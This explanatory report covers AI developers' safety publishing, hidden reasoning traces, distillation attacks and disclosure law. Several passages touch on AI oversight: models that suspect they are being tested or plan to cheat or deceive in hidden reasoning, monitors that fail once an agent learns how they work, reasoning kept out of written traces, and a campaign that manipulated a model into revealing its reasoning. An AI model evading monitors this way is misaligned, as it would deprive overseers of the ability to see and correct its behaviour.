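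The companies have less reason to work on some subjects than on others. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* identified three that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up: safety when many AI systems interact, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. The prediction was too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic's alignment blog has included an open-source copy of one for outsiders to study.

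Developers were still publishing safety work in the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a post on its Astra model's most dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for them (listed at OpenAI's *Security*). In November, it described its defences against distillation and offered advice to other developers. Outsiders also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. These examples fit the pattern in the table because they show how a company controls its models but not how it trains them.

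### Google DeepMind's restrictions

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers, including ones that contained sensitive details about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

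These restrictions had different purposes. A six-month delay protects a lead over competitors. Blocking an unflattering comparison protects only the company's reputation, because the comparison gives competitors nothing to copy. The delay can also do harm if it covers safety methods. In the earlier example, if four competitors go without the method for six months, its inventor loses 2, and the other developers lose just as much.

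It is less clear how far the rules affected safety research. Carlini, who left a month before the newspaper's report, had found it considerably harder to get security papers approved and had published only by forcing them through. In January 2026, Finke mentioned that safety researchers at DeepMind reported more difficulty getting permission to publish. Shah told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that he wanted to keep publishing papers on evaluations "where we can". It is unclear whether the six-month delay still applies. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* that DeepMind staff in London were objecting in November 2026 to contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, but those contracts are not rules about research papers.

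Google was also late to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and risk assessments, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

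Shah thinks that people expect too much of model cards. Readers can learn little from a score of 10 out of 12 on a hacking test unless they know how hard the tasks were, and outside auditors who can examine individual answers can judge better. New evaluations also take much longer to prepare for a paper than for internal use, so a delay in publishing doesn't necessarily mean that the company is hiding something. When Shah asked policy experts how they used model cards, some said they liked having details on how DeepMind tests for particular risks, but they had usually not heard of the paper that explained the tests more fully.

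These are good reasons to publish the technical details elsewhere, but they don't justify publishing the model card late. Readers use model cards to check whether a company tested a model before release, and a paper published a year later is too late for that.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it can show that a model has misunderstood its instructions, suspects it is being tested or is considering a way to cheat. The trace can be misleading, since it may leave out what led to the answer. Even so, O’Shei (2026) calls it "often the first indicator that an autonomous process is going astray" in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

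Developers usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, or none of it, partly to guard against distillation. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces are a prime target because they show how a model reaches an answer. A copier can ask for the reasoning directly, ask the model to correct another model's reasoning, or ask it to explain how it grades answers.

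OpenAI found an organised attempt to extract its model's hidden reasoning, which had begun by early July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, according to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence for the link.

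OpenAI also compared student models trained on exact traces with others trained on summaries, using tasks in programming and defensive security. Those trained on exact traces did better. Because similar skills can help hackers, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting traces as a matter of safety as well as business.

OpenAI's new defences check the text that a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, the system deletes the reasoning that followed, so that the user can't trick the model into explaining it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). An attacker who needed about two attempts to get a reasoning trace would now need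 about 500. A million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces, although OpenAI would have many chances to notice the attacker and close their accounts.

OpenAI gave another reason for hiding traces when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. It wanted to use the traces to monitor the model, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The raw text might then contain things OpenAI didn't want customers to see. If customers could read it, the company would be under pressure to clean it up, which would make the traces less useful as a warning. This is a good argument for hiding raw traces from the public, but it doesn't apply to researchers who want to study them in confidence.

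Outside researchers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous task because it recognised the danger or because it recognised that it was being tested. They can't check whether the summary left out a plan to deceive the user, or measure how often the model's reasoning disagrees with its answer. Researchers could also lose access if their experiments look like attacks, for example because they ask a model thousands of times to explain its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people use every extraction method it lists for harmless purposes too, which makes real attacks hard to detect.

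O'Shei argues that customers lose out too, because they pay for the reasoning and need it to see what an AI agent is doing. If they see only a summary, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run for longer before anyone notices.

Researchers can still run open-weight models and record their full reasoning. They can use these models to develop a method for detecting deception, for example. But they can't learn from them whether the method works on the most capable closed models, which developers may have trained differently.

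Developers give selected evaluators more access. METR, for example, read the unedited reasoning of internal models in its pilot at four companies. A developer can therefore protect its reasoning traces from copying and still let an outsider check them. But the developer chooses the outsider, and researchers without an agreement cannot repeat the evaluator's work.

Access to traces will also be less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* carried a report that Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. An evaluator who read everything such a model wrote down might still miss an important part of its reasoning.

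### The lesson from computer security

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether hiding how a system works makes it safer. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Most experts now agree with him and use "security by obscurity" as a criticism.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) think AI developers could learn from this history. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make an attack harder. But a company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is, and outsiders who could have found its mistakes never get the chance. The US standards agency therefore requires candidates for new encryption standards to publish their full designs so that anyone can try to break them. Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the company privately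 and publish once it has had time to fix the problem.

The AI field has no such settled habits yet. Hall, Mundahl and Park note that many AI companies' terms of use forbid or discourage the experiments needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced similar hostility in earlier decades. Even in ordinary software, openness helps only if somebody examines the code, and Shah's experience with unread papers suggests that the same is true in AI.

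The comparison with cryptography works well for monitoring. If a monitor catches an AI agent only because the agent does not know how the monitor works, it will fail once the agent finds out. A developer could publish the general design, as a cryptographer would, and keep secret only the details it can easily change, such as the exact test questions or the alarm threshold.

Separating what can be published from what must stay secret is harder with reasoning traces than with codes. A cryptographer can publish a code's design without revealing any messages, because the security depends on a short key that users can replace if it leaks. Traces have no such key, so anyone who can freely inspect enough of them can also use them to train a competing model.

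Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix. A software company can often repair a single error and send out an update, but an AI developer may have to retrain its model, and similar attacks may still work afterwards. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't update every copy. Researchers might therefore have to wait longer before publishing a flaw, or describe it without explaining how to exploit it. Some information never becomes safe to publish, such as a test question that contains a working step towards a biological weapon.

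### Which safety knowledge is most exposed?

Greater secrecy would probably affect interpretability tools and general evaluation methods the least. Researchers can develop many of them on open models, and a developer that publishes one reveals little about how it trained its own models. Interpretability was the largest category in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers.

Developers are more likely to keep safety training methods secret, because they may not be able to explain how they made their newest models safe without describing part of the training recipe. Stronger patents could help a little by giving published methods some protection. But infringement would still be hard to detect, so developers would have good reason to keep their best methods secret.

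Raw traces and records of how models behave in ordinary use are the most at risk of being withheld. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have their internal incident reports and full logs of what users ask and how models respond. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical or financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and the companies' own legal liabilities. The figure for universities was 6%, so the companies' secrecy may not be the main reason for the shortage of such papers. Still, university researchers can do little work on real use without the data. A company that released its logs might expose its customers' private conversations, give competitors training data and help people who want to sue it. Patents would not remove these risks, because a record of a model's failures is not an invention.

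## Can the law require disclosure without destroying the secret?

Unless the law requires disclosure, a developer chooses which test results, incident records and reasoning traces outsiders may see. Such a law need not destroy the developer's trade secrets, because information shared in confidence remains a trade secret. Legislators therefore have to decide both what developers must disclose and to whom.

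### Publication, reporting, inspection and proof

Suppose a government wants to know whether a developer uses at least 10% of its computing power for safety work. METR had planned to study a similar question at Anthropic before the company dropped it. A law could approach the question in several ways:

| Method | What the developer does | Who learns the exact figure | What everyone else must trust |
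|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Puts the figure on its website | Everyone, including competitors | That the figure is true |
| Confidential report | Sends the figure to a regulator | The regulator | That the figure is true and the regulator would act on a bad one |
| Inspection | Opens its records to an approved auditor, who says whether it reached 10% | The auditor | The auditor's skill and independence |
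| Proof | Supplies a mathematical proof that its records add up to at least 10% | Nobody outside the company | That the records are complete and correctly labelled |

A law can combine these methods, for example by requiring a public summary and a fuller confidential report. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that when such combinations are possible, secrecy is justified much less often than people assume. They write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, but the reasoning also applies to safety information, because competitors, regulators and the public want different facts for different purposes.

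### What do the new laws require?

In early December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only state law in force on the safety of frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

| Law | What the public gets | What the authorities get | What the developer may withhold as a trade secret | Who can check that claim |
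|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Parts of published documents | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Whatever is "necessary" to protect the secret | A new state office, which can also write rules |
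| Illinois's SB 315 | A summary of an annual audit and a redacted copy of the report | The redacted copy | Parts of the audit report | The attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the training data, and in some cases summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request; full safety documents from companies that follow the code | Sensitive parts of public versions | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

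SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do about it and how they protect its weights. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Their quarterly reports on internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law.

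New York replaced its original law with one closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The quarterly summaries will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office within the department can make further rules. The office might be able to use that power to make developers justify their redactions in detail.

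Illinois is the first state to require an independent annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, but the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state (DLA Piper, 2026). The state will therefore receive the public version, even though it does not compete with the developer.

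The EU separates what developers tell the regulator from what they tell the public more than California does. As Steptoe explains, developers must keep documentation of how they trained and tested a model and give it to the AI Office on request. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models send the office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The regulator can therefore learn much more than in California, though the public may learn less. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

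Whether a law applies can also depend on facts a company keeps secret. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, most of those models fall outside the definition. Outsiders cannot check the count. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition and consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

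### Do trade secret exceptions let developers avoid accountability?

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised the trade secret exceptions in the New York, California, Illinois and Michigan laws when they were still bills. A method of safety testing can itself be a trade secret. If a developer invented a very efficient test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description from its public framework. Readers could not then tell whether the test was any good.

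A developer might also use an untested trade secret claim to hide something embarrassing. Hattingh proposed barring developers from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk. Hattingh also proposed requiring developers to send their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the developer.

California adopted neither proposal. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and to keep the original text for five years. The law sets out no procedure for contesting a redaction.

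Developers still face some legal risk if they redact too much. SB 53 requires redactions to be "necessary", so a company that redacts something only because it is embarrassing breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general must first suspect a problem in text that nobody outside the company has read. The penalty is also small relative to the developers' size. The law's main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

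A better defence of SB 53 is that it lets developers redact the documents they publish but, as Martinez points out, not their reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Martinez sees this as a problem for developers that have promised other companies confidentiality, but it also means that the state can learn things the public cannot. However, the quarterly reports contain only summaries written by the developer.

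Summaries weaken Hattingh's argument in one way, because a developer that has to publish only a summary will seldom need to redact anything, so the trade secret exception may not matter much. They strengthen it in another, because the developer can leave out an inconvenient fact without showing that anything is missing. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research needed no redaction, although its private report said AI might have done so. An auditor who could compare the two versions revealed the difference, which a procedure for challenging redactions would not have done.

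Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, offers another reply to Hattingh. Letting developers redact trade secrets works as a "safety valve", because a company that can protect its secrets has less reason to ask a court to strike down the whole law. That is a good reason to have an exception, but not to let the developer alone decide when it applies. The EU's highest court reached such a compromise in 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. If a company says explaining such a decision would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

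### The constitutional limit in the United States

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data on its pesticides. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to publish much of that data, and Monsanto sued.

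The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could reasonably expect its secrets to stay secret, and publishing them could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might publish the data but submitted it anyway to sell pesticides. It had no similar claim for that data, or for data it submitted before 1972, when the law gave no guarantee.

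The Court let the law stand, contrary to Hattingh, who writes that the Court struck down part of it. It told Monsanto to seek compensation instead of an order blocking publication. The Constitution may therefore make it expensive, but not illegal, for the federal government to publish a trade secret.

A later case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), went further in protecting companies. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients, and planned to publish the lists if that could reduce public health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court found they could reasonably expect it because of a long American tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret. The lead opinion also did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes was a fair exchange for the disclosure.

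Hattingh fears that AI law will repeat this history. If states let developers withhold every trade secret now, developers may later persuade a court that they invested on the understanding that this would continue. He therefore wants the public interest exception in place from the start.

The danger is real, but it is smaller when secrets become obsolete quickly. If better methods replace existing AI methods at a rate of 50% a year, about 8% of a developer's current secrets will still be useful in five years. A legislature could announce stricter disclosure rules in advance and apply them only to later work. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that then chose to continue would have a weak claim. *Reilly* leaves some doubt, because a court might again infer an expectation of secrecy from tradition. But frontier AI has no century-old tradition of secrecy, and its developers were publishing freely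 until a few years ago.

Redactions under SB 53 could also expire, like those in audits. Developers must keep the unredacted originals for five years, after which the law lets them destroy the text they redacted. Only about 4% of a secret's value comes after those five years, so California could instead require developers to publish that text, except where it would still endanger security.

### xAI's lawsuit

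A case over another California law, AB 2013, is testing how much disclosure states can require. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI models. The summary must cover the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The law applies to models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

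Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that the law takes its property. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that a summary must reveal valuable secrets. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a clever new rule for filtering data. The company could disclose that it filters its data and still keep the rule secret.

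If a summary revealed something valuable, a court would normally weigh the company's financial loss, the public purpose of the law and what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested. xAI's argument is strongest for the models it released before the law existed, because it can't now avoid the requirement by withdrawing from California. But AI regulation was so new when xAI began collecting data that the company had little reason to assume none would follow.

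In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land reports that he found xAI's account of its trade secrets too general, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the order criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that wants to protect a secret in court may have to describe it to the judge more precisely than it would like.

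xAI's other main argument is more dangerous to transparency laws in general. A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use. The easiest for a state to pass applies to factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's products. An intermediate test asks whether the law demands more than it needs to, and the strictest is one that laws rarely survive.

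Bernal used the intermediate test and thought there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the ruling, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If the judges choose the strictest test, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws could be at risk too. A spokesperson for a group supporting California told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

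Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, not judgements. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required the services to give opinions on what was harmful. Those reports went to the attorney general, so keeping reports unpublished does not necessarily avoid this problem. A November 2026 decision by the same court roughly fits this distinction between facts and judgements. It let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

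AB 2013 and SB 53 are therefore open to different legal challenges. AB 2013 does not protect trade secrets, though most of what it requires developers to disclose is factual. SB 53 does protect them, but it also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk, which involves a good deal of judgement. California could argue that SB 53 does not make developers repeat the state's opinions, because it lets each one use its own framework and definitions of danger.

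### Chemicals and fracking

American regulators have decades of experience with companies that claim secrecy for safety information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and could mark information in the notice as confidential. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. The EPA suspected some claims were unjustified but lacked the staff to challenge many of them. When it did challenge a claim, the company usually withdrew it.

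Congress changed the procedure in 2016. Companies must now justify most secrecy claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. In 2019, before the agency had reviewed most of the older claims, companies were still hiding the identities of just under a fifth of the roughly 40,000 chemicals in use. That figure can't be compared directly with the 95%, because a notice counts towards the 95% even if the company hides only one minor detail.

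The Act also generally bars companies from keeping health and safety studies confidential, however valuable the studies are, although companies can withhold details of how they make the chemical. An AI law could similarly require developers to disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests but not the training recipe. The line between safety information and trade secrets would be less clear for AI, because competitors could also learn from test results what a model can do.

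Another comparison is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground to release oil and gas. Many states require them to list the chemicals in the fluid. A 2015 EPA analysis of lists from 2011 to 2013 found that companies had withheld 11% of the ingredients, but more than 70% of the lists were missing at least one. These figures are consistent, because if each ingredient has an 11% chance of being secret, a list of ten has a 69% chance of missing at least one. Withholding a small share of items can therefore leave most documents incomplete, and the missing item may be the one a doctor or safety researcher needs.

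The form of the disclosure affects how much companies hide. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) found that companies withheld ingredients much less often when they listed all the chemicals in a fracking fluid together, without saying which product each came from. Neighbours can still find out what went into the ground from such a list, and it is hard for competitors to use it to copy a particular product. A frontier developer could likewise report every kind of dangerous behaviour it found in a year without linking each one to a training method.

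Hattingh cites the federal rules on hazardous chemicals, and several states' fracking rules, as evidence that governments can make companies defend their secrecy claims. Under the federal rules, members of the public can also petition for a challenge. The EPA's experience before 2016 suggests the power to challenge claims does little if the agency rarely uses it. Reviewing AI claims should be more manageable, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas the EPA deals with thousands of chemicals. But the reviewers would need to understand how developers train models, and most people with that knowledge work for those companies.

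### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography lets a company prove some facts about a document or calculation that it keeps secret. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same fingerprint.

If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of METR's unredacted assessment, a parliamentary committee that later obtained the full text could confirm that nobody had altered it since. A fingerprint of a single redacted number would be less safe. If the number were a speed-up between 1.00 and 3.00, a competitor could fingerprint all 201 possible values and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company would have to add a long random string to the number first and keep the string secret. SB 53 could require a fingerprint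 with every redacted document, which would make it hard for a developer to rewrite the original undetected during the five years it must keep it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A developer could first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights. After running an auditor's test, it could prove that the weights with this fingerprint produced the answers, which is often called provable inference. The auditor would know that the developer hadn't substituted a safer model, without seeing the weights. In some versions, the developer also wouldn't see some of the test questions, so it couldn't train on those.

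These proofs take much more computing power than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. A method that needs less computing power uses a chip with a secure area that signs a record of which program it ran. People who rely on that record must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The assumption about tampering is larger here than it would be for a customer's phone, because the developer owns the building where the chip is.

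Even a perfect proof covers only the statement it proves. In the earlier example, a developer could prove that entries labelled "safety" make up at least 10% of its computing records, but the proof would not show whether the labels were right. Training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful, so somebody has to decide how much of that training counts as safety. The proof also would not reveal a data centre that the developer had left out of the records.

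Tests of dangerous abilities have the same limits. A proof can establish that a model scored 12% on a test, but a person must judge whether the test was hard enough and whether the model was trying. A proof could not confirm METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, because that was a judgement. Cryptography is most useful for checking that a developer tested the model it said it tested and has not changed the evidence since. Outsiders can't currently check even these narrow points without trusting the company or its auditor.

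### Is a secret worth less protection against a regulator?

A company that discloses a training method to a regulator in confidence loses no competitive advantage unless the information leaks. Protecting its investment is a reason to withhold the method from competitors, but the company needs a different reason to withhold it from a regulator that must keep it confidential.

The best reason is the risk of a leak, which grows with the number of agencies that hold the secret. Suppose four governments each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of discovery, raising it from 5% to 9%. In the base case, the secret's value falls 21%, from 667 to 526. If inventions become obsolete at 50% a year, it falls 6%, from 154 to 145. The governments could reduce the loss by inspecting sensitive material at the company's offices instead of keeping copies. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services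 must already limit access to the quarterly reports to staff who need them.

Companies may also worry that officials will later work for a competitor, or that one agency will pass information to another. In California, for example, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, though they must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. These concerns justify strict rules on handling the information, but they do not justify withholding it.

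A company may fear that the regulator will use the information against it. That fear is often reasonable, but it has nothing to do with trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should accept a secrecy claim at face value when the person making it also benefits from avoiding scrutiny. They suggest using evidence that reveals no secrets, such as a pattern of errors, to decide when a company must explain itself and disclose more. For a frontier developer, a serious incident or a large gap between its own test results and an outsider's could trigger that requirement.

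American courts have often accepted secrecy claims against people who are not competitors. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 criminal proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, a California court reasoned that the defence had less need for the code because patents and published articles already described the method.

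That argument overestimates what a patent can show. When outsiders were finally able to examine the code of a similar program, FST, they found that it left out some of the DNA data. The documentation did not make this apparent, and the omission later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A general description of a method can be accurate even when the program that implements it has a serious flaw. If frontier developers patented more of their methods, they could make the same argument to a regulator.

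The case for confidential disclosure is therefore strong, but if only the regulator sees the evidence, the public can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. The EPA, for example, left thousands of doubtful claims unchallenged for decades. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of combined, anonymized information on serious AI incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved, and the office must by law leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret.
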